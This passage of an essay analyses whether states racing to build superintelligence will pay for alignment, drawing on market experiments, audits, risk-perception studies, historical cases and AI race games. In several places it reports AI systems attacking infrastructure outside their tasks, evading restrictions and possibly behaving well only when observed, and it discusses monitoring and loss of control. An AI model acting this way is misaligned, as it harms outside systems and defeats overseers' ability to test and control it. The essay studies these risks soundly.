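| None | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% |
| Verifiability, reputation and competition | 93% | 46% | 36% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Ruled out |
| Liability and verifiability | 82% | 81% | Ruled out |

Theory predicted that verifiability would work as well as liability, but on its own it had almost no effect. The prediction depends on sellers setting prices that earn them the same profit on both treatments, so that they have no reason to cheat, and only about 4% of prices did this. Reputation brought in more customers and reduced the rate at which sellers billed the cheap treatment as the expensive one from 88% to 62%. But it didn't make sellers less likely to give the cheap treatment for serious problems.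 Without any safeguards, 27% of sellers still provided the right treatment in every round, but the average buyer earned 1.0, less than they would have earned by not buying.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports on a similar experimental market with AI agents as the buyers and sellers. Under verifiability, no buyer approached a seller, whatever goal the researchers had given the sellers. This was partly because most sellers set prices that gave them an obvious incentive to cheat.

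Liability had an advantage in the student experiment because the rules made it impossible for sellers to break. Buyers also saw their earnings after each round, so they could tell when a treatment had failed. A state that buys an AI doesn't get such regular feedback about how it would behave in a crisis, so reputation would probably help the state even less. Dulleck and colleagues note that other experiments found large benefits from reputation in markets for experience goods, and suggest that this is because buyers in those markets always find out when they have been cheated.

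### What a government can demand from developers

The equivalent of liability in the experiment would be a rule that no developer can supply an AI that is less aligned than the state needs. A government can pass such a law and punish failures afterwards, but it cannot make the law impossible to break. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* points out that American law already requires developers to take reasonable care. Fathom has an interest here because it promotes private oversight of AI, but it seems right that the courts already provide some liability. Zhang and colleagues find that liability directly raises the cost of selling an unreliable model, so it can improve quality even if few users understand the certificates.

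Liability works best for failures that a court can observe, such as a deleted database. It would do little to deter a developer, or a state, from risking a global catastrophe. A government could fine developers for smaller failures, but fines would also give developers a reason to hide those failures.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) finds that taxing developers for the harm they risk is also inadequate, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs. It proposes that the regulator decide whether a system needs a limited trial, then use the results to release or withdraw it. This should work well for faults that show up in a trial, but a system that behaves well only when observed would pass the trial just as it passes other tests.

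Governments can check what an AI developer has done by demanding training records, questioning staff and putting inspectors inside the company. An inspector could confirm that the developer used a fifth of its computing power for safety work, but this would not show that the work was enough.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers have avoided the standards of proof that American defence systems normally have to meet. They contrast this with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who recommended that each person's annual risk of death from nuclear power be no more than about 1 in 10,000, with a target of 1 in 100 million. The test in the example leaves a 13% chance of misalignment. If a misaligned AI had even a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone in a given year, each person's risk of death that year would be 1.3 in 10,000,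 above Starr's upper limit. A government that applied such a standard to superintelligence would need much better evidence than current tests provide.

One proposal is to license private auditors and require AI developers to pay them for oversight. The case for this, as LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes it, is that auditors would be closer to the technology than any agency and that competition would discipline them. But an audit is also a credence good. If developers choose their auditors, they may prefer lenient ones, and the government will struggle to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. The government could reduce this problem by choosing and paying the auditors itself. Even then, an honest auditor can't certify that an AI is aligned, because nobody knows how to measure alignment.

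The government could also refuse to buy from a developer whose earlier systems misbehaved. But only a few companies can build the most advanced AI, so excluding one might slow the country down in the race. And a good record with weaker systems is little evidence that the first system with a real chance of escaping control is aligned.

A state that builds its own AI doesn't have to worry about a contractor's profits, but it still has to rely on the people who run the programme. They know more about it than the state's leaders do, and they may win promotion for meeting deadlines and passing tests.

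### The case that alignment is partly checkable

A defender of the private-good argument can reply that a state needs only enough information to reward better work, not certainty. The record of Astra suggests that it can get some of that information.

Small failures are often visible, and developers learn from them. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would attack infrastructure outside its assigned task when the task was extremely hard. At maximum effort and without production safeguards, Sol did this 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to target this test. In another test, which OpenAI built after Astra's training had finished, Sol tried to get round a restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These results would be hard to explain if Astra had only memorised the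 answers to particular tests.

Developers also advertise such results. OpenAI's product announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the company's most aligned and says customers can delegate to it with more confidence. This suggests that customers will pay for signs of alignment, but a claim that attracts customers needs independent checking.

Audits can provide some of that checking. In one version of AISI's test, Astra attacked targets outside its assigned exercise in 12% of runs. It had earlier scored zero on OpenAI's own test for similar behaviour. The tests differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but a state that had seen only OpenAI's result would have been too optimistic.

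Interpretability research could help more, because it examines a model's internal computations and not just its behaviour. It might reveal the aims of a system that acts well under observation. If such methods reduced the share of misaligned systems that pass the example's test from 60% to 10%, a pass would lower the chance of misalignment to 2.5%, and the test would be worth 17.2 to the state instead of 7.2. OpenAI is investigating ways to monitor a model's internal activity in case its written reasoning becomes less useful. This shows that a developer sees value in these methods, but it isn't evidence that they will work on a superintelligence.

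A state may even prefer an AI that is somewhat less aligned on average if the state can better predict that AI's bias. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) studies this trade-off between the expected size of an AI's bias and its designer's uncertainty about that bias. Suppose one AI always overstates the number of enemy tanks by 10. The state can subtract 10 and get the right answer. Another AI overstates the number by either 0 or 12, with equal probability, and the state doesn't know which. Its average error is only 6, but if the state subtracts 6, the state's estimate will be off by 6 in either case.

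How easily an AI can be checked depends partly on how its developer builds it. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes experts' fears that other companies will copy and extend Astra's design until nobody can read their models' reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that the design didn't cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. Even so, any company in a race would be tempted to adopt a design that is cheaper to run, even if it is harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told OpenAI's chief scientist that other companies might take the design further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

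A state also has to be willing to act on a bad result. In the example, a system that fails the test has a 91% chance of being misaligned, so deploying it is worth about −82. A state with no rival would shelve it. But if shelving it meant that a rival would win, and the state valued that outcome at −90, it would deploy the system anyway. The test would have no value to that state, because the result would not change its decision.

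## How leaders treat small chances of disaster

In the two-programme example, the state multiplied the chance of losing control by what it stood to lose. Real leaders may instead treat a 5% chance as zero or as 10%, and people in experiments have made both mistakes.

### Reading about a risk and living with it

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a sure gain of 3 and an 80% chance of 4. The gamble is worth 3.2 on average, but only 20% of people took it. According to prospect theory, their explanation of such choices, people act as if unlikely outcomes were more likely than they are. Here the unlikely outcome is getting nothing, which has a 20% chance.

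In a 1992 version of the theory, they estimated the weight people give to a loss with probability p:

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

A 1% chance then counts as about 4%, and a 5% chance as about 11%. In the two-programme example, the state refused to give up 10 to reduce the risk of losing control from 5% to 1%, because the reduction was worth only 8. A leader who weighted the risks this way would value the reduction at about 0.07 × 200, or 14, and would make the trade. Overweighting could therefore lead a selfish state to do some of the safety work it would otherwise skip.

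But Kahneman and Tversky told people the odds. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested what happens when people have to find out the odds themselves. The researchers gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of options. Half the students read a description of the odds. The other half saw two buttons, one for each option. Pressing a button produced a random outcome from that option, and students could press the buttons as often as they liked before choosing one option to play for real money. The table shows four of the six problems.

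| Options | Choice that gives weight to the rare outcome | Chosen after reading the odds | Chosen after experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for certain, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 64% | 28% |
| Gain 3 for certain, or an 80% chance of 4 | Gain 3 for certain | 64% | 12% |
| Gain 3 for certain, or a 10% chance of 32 | 10% chance of 32 | 48% | 20% |
| A 25% chance of 3, or a 2.5% chance of 32 | 2.5% chance of 32 | 64% | 12% |

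The first row is closest to a decision about safety. Most students who read about the large loss accepted a small loss to avoid it, but 72% of those who relied on experience took the risk. In all six problems, the rare outcome had less influence on students who relied on experience, and five of the differences were statistically significant.

One reason is that people stop looking too soon. The median student pressed the buttons only 15 times per problem. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option with a 10% chance of disaster, they will see an average of two disasters each, but about 392 of them will see one or none.

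Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that such unlucky samples explain the whole effect. Barron and Ursino disagree in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013). The dispute matters for governments because accurate briefings would solve the problem if Fox and Hadar were right. But the effect of a briefing may fade with experience. When people know the odds and choose repeatedly, they tend to start by paying 1 to avoid a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, then switch to the gamble after fewer than five rounds of feedback.

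The sums in these experiments were small and "rare" meant any chance up to 20%, so they are weak evidence about how a president would treat a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. Hertwig and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which a parent reads that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccination, while the doctor has vaccinated many children and probably never seen one. Officials who use AI every day are like the doctor. She is right to recommend the vaccine, but she can also look up what happened to other doctors' patients, whereas officials have no records of previous superintelligences to check.

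### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a system has a 1% chance of severe failure each time a state deploys it. The chance that it gets through 50 deployments without one is 0.99^50, or about 61%. So the state will probably have a perfect safety record after 50 deployments, even though the system is dangerous.

A record of successful deployments is some evidence that the risk is low. If officials begin by thinking that the risk per deployment is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, then 50 successes should reduce their belief in the higher figure from 50% to 38%. They would need about 300 successes to bring it below 5%. This calculation assumes that the deployments are alike, but a state in a race keeps replacing its systems with more capable ones.

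NASA made a mistake of this kind with the space shuttle. In January 1986 Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. Their estimates ranged from around 1 in 100, from working engineers, to as low as 1 in 100,000, from managers. The shuttle had flown 24 times before without losing a crew. At a risk of 1 in 100, there is a 79% chance of 24 safe flights, so the record fit the engineers' figure almost as well as the managers'. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

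Feynman suspected that managers either exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to protect its funding or communicated remarkably little with their engineers. The night before Challenger's final launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, advised against flying because cold weather might stiffen the rubber seals. NASA officials challenged this advice, and the company's managers withdrew it. The senior officials who approved the launch never heard about the argument.

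A head of government would be even further from an AI programme's engineers than NASA's leaders were from Thiokol's. An engineer's "1 in 100" could easily become "very unlikely" in a summary for a minister, who might take that to mean 1 in a million.

### Voters and terms of office

A leader who understood the risk might still see little political benefit in reducing it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the incumbent party's share of the vote by about 0.77 percentage points. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes, although each dollar prevented an estimated $15 of future damage. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent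 an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra found little evidence that voters fail to reward preparedness because they are shortsighted, despite the reference to myopia in their paper's title. Voters didn't reward it even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term. They also didn't reward relief that benefited a whole community, such as clearing debris. They rewarded only private goods, in the form of direct payments to individuals. This is discouraging for AI safety, because preventing a catastrophe is a public good and voters receive no payment for it.

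Short terms of office can still discourage a leader from spending on prevention. About $7 of the $15 estimate is damage prevented in a single election cycle, but the study measured this in the cycle after the spending, when a second-term president would have left office. Chinese leaders face this problem less, although their subordinates may have stronger reasons to hide bad news.

Other researchers think voters care more about prevention than their votes suggest. According to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), surveys and referendums show broad support for prevention, and Healy and Malhotra never asked voters what they wanted. In a 2023 study, the median respondent allocated 52% of $100 million to relief and 48% to preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* adds that legislators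 typically think the public cares more about relief.

These findings are compatible, because people may support prevention when a pollster asks about it and then not notice whether their president paid for it. A leader's decision about AI depends on whether a careful programme would win votes, and Healy and Malhotra's evidence suggests it wouldn't win many. But if legislators are wrong about public opinion, somebody could correct them fairly easily.

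### How sure security officials are

People who work on national security may judge risks better than students and voters do. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested this on 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials made 63,130 estimates of the chances that statements about international affairs were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

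When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they claimed to be certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About 68% of them would have scored better by answering "50%" to every question. Reading for two minutes about earlier participants' overconfidence helped, but officials who did so still scored worse on average than if they had always answered "50%".

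Officials were also too ready to believe whatever claim they were considering. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such pairs of questions should add up to 100%, but they added up to 110%.

This bias could make officials too worried about AI or not worried enough, depending on the question they ask. Advisers may be too confident that an AI will stay under control if the president asks whether it will, but may overestimate the risk of escape if he asks whether it might escape. In a race, the natural questions are probably "Is China about to overtake us?" and "Is our system ready?" Being too confident that the answer to either is yes would encourage the state to hurry.

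The survey measured quick intuitions, and officials presumably take more care over real decisions. It also provides little evidence about very rare events, because many of the statements were true. Friedman argues that intuitions still matter because first impressions influence later analysis and leaders often decide without much analysis. He cites the invasion of Iraq, before which senior members of the Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks.

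### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

At secret meetings of American physicists in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller raised the unlikely possibility that an atomic bomb could set fire to the air. The bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would release more heat and cause more fusion until the reaction had spread through the whole atmosphere.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the meetings, took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the bomb project. Hans Bethe checked Teller's calculations and found unjustified assumptions in them. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe said in 1982 that he had never believed in the danger and wouldn't have bothered to make the trip.

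Teller later worked through the problem with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. For the fire to spread, the reactions in the heated air would have to produce energy faster than the air radiated it away. When the physicists were unsure of a number, they chose one that exaggerated the danger. They still found that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions produced it, and that heating enough air to a dangerous temperature would take a far larger bomb than any being considered at the time.

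Their report dates from August 1946, a year after the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945. On the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein says the physicists probably used similar reasoning before the test, though it is unclear whether it was exactly the same. He adds that the report ends less confidently than people usually assume. It concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but recommends further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

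Compton is said to have set a limit on the acceptable risk. The story comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. In the passage quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* instead reports that he calculated the odds as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth as large. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance of igniting the atmosphere. The 1946 report compares energy gains with losses and doesn't estimate a probability of disaster. The threshold is therefore too poorly attested to cite as government policy.

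With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk threshold of three in a million would have meant accepting about 7,000 expected deaths, some 400 of them American. The war killed more than 400,000 Americans. A government that counted only its own citizens' deaths could have accepted a much higher risk if it thought the bomb would shorten the war.

An estimate this low also depends on the calculation being right. Suppose there was a 1-in-1,000 chance that the physicists had made a serious mistake, and a 1-in-100 chance of disaster if they had. The possibility of a mistake would alone create a risk of 1 in 100,000, more than three times Compton's supposed limit. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg make this general point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Bomb designers did make a mistake in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times its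 predicted force because they had overlooked a reaction in the lithium fuel.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* links the decision to go ahead with the bomb partly to the fear that Nazi Germany was building one. That fear explains why the project began, but Germany had surrendered two months before the Trinity test. The test seems to have gone ahead because the physicists believed their calculations that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and because the United States was still at war with Japan. A few doubts remained. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, saw a longer and brighter flash than he expected and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

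In 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman worried that an underwater nuclear test might ignite the sea. He complained in a letter that the arguments for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. The letter reached General Groves, who had run the wartime project, but Wellerstein doesn't know whether it changed anything. A 1979 study concluded that no nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans.

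I think this case mildly supports the private-good argument, because people inside a secret military programme took an unlikely catastrophe seriously enough to investigate it without outside pressure. But they could settle the question with physics they mostly understood, and nobody can do a similar calculation for a superintelligence.

### Why states sometimes overspend on unlikely threats

Governments sometimes take unlikely dangers seriously. In 2011, the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart estimated that the increase in American domestic security spending since the September 11 attacks would be worth its cost only if it prevented more than four attacks a day on the scale of the failed Times Square bombing of 2010. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the government to respond to a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were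 helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. If officials treated loss of control this way, they might spend too much on preventing it.

After 2001, American leaders applied this caution selectively. In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but Iraq was using them for rockets. The administration exaggerated the danger from an enemy while neglecting the danger that its own invasion would go badly. Its spending on disasters was similarly selective. Healy and Malhotra found that federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 to $0.53 per person between the 2000 and 2004 election cycles. Total preparedness spending, which included grants to fire departments that were mostly related to terrorism, rose from $1.75 to $3.55 per person.

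Floods and hurricanes had vivid precedents, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency was responsible for dealing with them. Terrorism also had vivid precedents and a responsible agency, but unlike floods and hurricanes, it involved an enemy. It seems likely that the enemy made the difference, though a few cases can't prove it. People get angry at an enemy, and a leader who appears weak against one may lose office.

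Loss of control presents no obvious enemy, at least while the AI appears to be obeying. In an AI race, that enemy is the rival state, and fear of it encourages leaders to move faster. This could change if officials came to see escaped AI systems as hostile forces, as the former Pentagon official Mark Beall does.

No superintelligence has ever escaped control, and the incidents so far, such as the attack on Hugging Face, have been much less frightening than September 11. The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They are right, but Fearon's difficulty is still a political problem, because officials will struggle to get money for a danger they can't describe.

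Responsibility for safety is also weak. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models but doesn't run the programmes that build them. The people running a national AI programme would be responsible for both speed and safety, and their superiors could see a rival's progress much more easily than a small reduction in the chance of losing control.

If a security agency determined to prevent loss of control overreacts to the risk, it is more likely to fund research generously than to slow the programme. Security agencies like larger budgets, so they might happily overspend on alignment research or monitoring equipment. A six-month delay gives them no new staff or equipment, and it may let the rival win.

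A disaster that killed many people but left the government in control would probably provoke a much stronger reaction, but the government might still spend money on the wrong problem. Friedman suggests that officials who have identified a threat overestimate the chance of meeting it again. After an AI shut down a power grid, for example, a government might spend heavily on protecting grids and much less on finding out whether its next AI would obey.

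## Why a state that is behind may accept the risk

Officials often misjudge small risks, but even a ruler who knew the odds exactly might choose a dangerous AI programme if the safer one would almost certainly lose the race. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. Someone who faces near-certain defeat takes a bad bet because it might avert that defeat and because others would bear most of the extra losses.

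Suppose a state is well behind its rival. With a careful programme, it has a 10% chance of winning the race and, if it wins, a 5% chance of losing control of its AI. With a hasty programme, it has a 35% chance of winning but, if it wins, a 40% chance of losing control. Victory with the AI under control is worth 100. The table shows what each programme is worth to the state's ruler (whoever heads the government) and to the country.

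| Whose interests | Cost of defeat | Cost of losing control | Careful programme | Hasty programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler's | 100 | 100 | 0.10 × 90 − 0.90 × 100 = −81 | 0.35 × 20 − 0.65 × 100 = −58 |
| The country's | 100 | 300 | 0.10 × 80 − 0.90 × 100 = −82 | 0.35 × (−60) − 0.65 × 100 = −86 |
| The country's, if it fears conquest | 300 | 300 | 0.10 × 80 − 0.90 × 300 = −262 | 0.35 × (−60) − 0.65 × 300 = −216 |

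In the first two rows, the ruler does better with haste, while the country does better with care. The only difference between the two is that losing control of the AI is three times as bad for the country as for the ruler. A ruler who would lose his office, and perhaps his life, in a defeat has little more to lose in a catastrophe, but his citizens would lose more in a catastrophe than in a defeat. Haste raises the chance that the state wins the race and then loses control of its AI. That chance is 0.5% with care and 14% with haste.

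The country should prefer care if losing control would be more than about 2.7 times as bad for it as defeat. That seems likely with superintelligence, since most nations survive losing a contest and a loss of control could kill everyone.

A ruler who is behind also has less reason to fund alignment, because he benefits from it only if he wins. With a 35% chance of winning, reducing the hasty programme's risk from 40% to 30% without delay is worth 0.35 × 0.10 × 200 = 7 to him. It would be worth 20 if he were certain to win.

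### Why losing rulers keep fighting

*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke 1994) studies how citizens can control a ruler who knows more about a foreign conflict than they do. Citizens can't tell whether a war was a sensible decision at the time, so they keep or remove the ruler based on its outcome. This discourages reckless wars, although it sometimes removes a ruler who made the best choice in a hard case. Judging rulers by outcomes also encourages a losing ruler to gamble on continuing a war that well-informed citizens would end, because he would lose office if he ended it.

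*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) shows that rulers may gamble even if citizens know as much as they do. In their model, a ruler cares only about staying in office and needs the support of a majority of a group called the selectorate, which can't commit to keeping a ruler who does badly. A slightly better outcome makes him much safer when he is near the point where he loses his majority, but a worse outcome hardly matters to him when he is far below it.

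The next table applies their formula to a selectorate of 200 people. Outcomes run from 0 (worst for the ruler's country) to 1 (best).

| Outcome if the ruler settles | Chance of staying in office | Gamble with the same average | Chance of staying in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8% | Even chance of 0.3 or 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 92% | Even chance of 0.5 or 0.7 | 75% |

The losing ruler triples his chance of survival by gambling, while the winning ruler does better to settle. The losing ruler would do just as well with an equal chance of 0 or 0.5, even though that gamble is much worse for his country. Neither ruler likes risk, so replacing a reckless ruler with a cautious one wouldn't solve the problem.

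Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany in the First World War. By the end of 1916, Germany's political leaders badly needed a peace they could present as good enough. They launched unrestricted submarine warfare knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war, as it did within months.

A ruler's expected fate after defeat also affects how much risk he will accept. In *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans argued that democratic leaders who lose wars usually keep their freedom, and that dictators can often suppress discontent after a moderate defeat. Rulers of regimes in between, such as Germany's, could expect exile, prison or death after even a moderate defeat, so they had little reason to settle for one. On this account, neither an American president nor a secure Chinese leader seems especially likely to gamble on AI, unless he expects the winner to depose him.

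Some differences between an AI race and a war also weaken the motive. The loser does not have to sign a surrender, and its ruler may be able to deny that the country is behind or leave office before the result is clear.

### Choosing between losses

There is also a psychological explanation. In their 1979 study, Kahneman and Tversky found that people who avoid gambles over gains often accept them over losses. Given a choice between a certain loss of 3 and an 80% chance of losing 4, 92% of people took the gamble, although its average loss was higher, at 3.2. A ruler who saw defeat as a sure loss might do the same. Unlike the ruler in the first example, he would be making a bad bet by his own standards.

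But I doubt that this adds much to the danger. People also feel losses more strongly than gains. Using Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 estimates of this effect and of how people weight probabilities, the country's careful programme scores about −96 and the hasty one about −114, so someone who chose this way on the country's behalf would still choose the careful one. People gamble most readily when the bad outcome is only slightly worse than the sure loss, and a loss of control could be far worse than defeat.

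### When the country would also choose haste

The last row of the first table describes a country that expects defeat to be as bad as losing control. In that case, haste is better for the country as well as for its ruler, by 46, so making him answer to his citizens wouldn't help.

In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. They give no evidence that any official has accepted such a risk. Still, an official who feared the rival enough could reason this way without being selfish or misjudging the odds.

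Defeat may not be as bad as extinction. Poland and Czechoslovakia regained their independence after four decades of Soviet domination, which an extinct nation could not do. However, Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and Rendall and colleagues consider this a reasonable fear. If it can, past recoveries are a poor guide to what defeat would mean.

A desperate state could also take risks with weapons it already has. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automating nuclear launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent. They also note that states have started preventive wars because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage.

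### Japan's decision for war in 1941

Japan attacked the United States in December 1941 although many of its leaders doubted that it could win a long war. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina that July, Washington froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil. Japan had been buying about four-fifths of its oil from America, and its reserves would last roughly two years. To get the oil back, it would probably have had to give up much of what it had conquered in China.

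Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, told the prime minister in 1940 that he could run wild for six months or a year in a war with the United States but had no confidence in what would follow. In September 1941 the navy's chief of staff, Nagano Osami, compared Japan to a patient who would slowly decline without an operation but might die from it. Japan attacked that December, and the war killed about three million Japanese.

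Scholars disagree about why Japan chose war with the United States in 1941. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 1988 that Tokyo held a long and painful debate between two repugnant options rather than rushing thoughtlessly into national suicide. The historian Eri Hotta, in *Japan 1941* (2013), thinks the war was avoidable. She describes leaders who privately doubted that Japan could win but wouldn't say so plainly in meetings, and drifted into a reckless gamble. The economic historian Makino Kuniaki uses prospect theory to explain why accurate reports about American strength didn't deter them.

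Japan's leaders may also have feared for their own safety. Naval officers had murdered a prime minister in 1932, and army officers had attempted a coup in 1936. Emperor Hirohito said after the war that a coup would have followed if he had refused to fight, although by then he had an obvious reason to excuse himself.

I find Hotta more persuasive on whether Japan had a choice. Withdrawing from China would have humiliated the army and might have ended careers or lives, but it would not have destroyed the country. Japan's leaders treated losing an empire as if it meant losing the nation. A state behind in an AI race could make the same mistake, especially if its chances of catching up were shrinking every month, as Japan's oil reserves were.

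### People and language models in a simulated race

Two experiments from 2026 use the same game to study how players behave in an AI race. In the first, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), online volunteers played in pairs, each representing a company. In every round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

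The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum that differed between groups.

| Maximum risk of a setback | People analysed | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han expected people to play more safely when the risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. People's willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices. The 10% group did play Unsafe more often, but it was recruited later and contained a much larger share of South Africans, so the lower risk may not be the only reason.

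The claim in the paper's title comes from an unplanned analysis. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). After a round in which the player chose Unsafe and the opponent chose Safe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. I would therefore put little weight on the title's claim. The opponent's behaviour was a much better predictor. When the race was level, players who had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

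The game also made losing almost as bad as winning and then suffering a setback. In a nine-round race, a loser kept less than 17 units, and a winner who suffered a setback kept nothing. Losers faced no setback, so a player who was behind had little to fear from one more Unsafe choice. The ruler in the first example is in a similar position. But the players had no citizens to protect and couldn't harm anyone outside the game, so the experiment can't show whether a real government would accept a shared catastrophe. It also can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to racing, because every player had a rival.

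In August, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reported the choices of seven language models playing the game, with 60 players for each model. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people.

Pham and colleagues also ran races between three to five copies of a model. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, as the falling-behind theory predicts. But when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the model chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Position made little difference for GPT-5.4-nano. Pham and colleagues point out that a player who often chooses Unsafe is more likely to be leading, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of position.

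Changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the boldest had a far larger effect, raising Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. These results are weak evidence of how states behave, but they suggest that a government that asks an AI whether to hurry may get an answer that depends heavily on how officials word the question.

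### Giving up, copying or making a deal

A state that is behind won't always gamble, because haste won't help enough if it is too far behind. In the first example, the ruler prefers haste only if it raises his chance of winning from 10% to at least 16%. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly finds that a weak laggard usually leaves a risky technology alone. If the hasty programme also cost the ruler more than 42, he would do better to stop racing.

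The state might instead copy its rival's AI. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage could make any lead short-lived. A ruler who expects to steal the winning system has less to fear from losing the race, and so less reason to hurry. However, a stolen AI might come without the staff and monitoring tools that kept it under control, and the thief would struggle to tell whether it was aligned.

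A deal could be better for both sides, but the ruler of the state that is behind may refuse one that his country should accept. Suppose the state ahead offers guarantees that would leave both the ruler and his country at −70. The country would gain, because its best alternative is worth −82, but the ruler would refuse because he can get −58 by gambling. The state ahead would have to offer enough to satisfy him as well.

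The state ahead may be unwilling to concede enough to keep its rival from taking the risk. According to Goemans and Fey, Britain understood in late 1916 how dangerous German submarines were, but was unwilling to offer terms that might have made Germany's gamble unnecessary.

### How the state ahead might respond

The state ahead will have its own reasons to hurry if it thinks its rival is desperate. Suppose it can choose between the fast programme, with a 20% chance of losing control, and the careful one, with a 5% chance. As before, victory is worth 100, and defeat and losing control are each worth −100. If its rival is careful, the state ahead wins 90% of the time with the careful programme and 95% with the fast one. If its rival hurries, it wins 65% of the time with the careful programme and 85% with the fast one.

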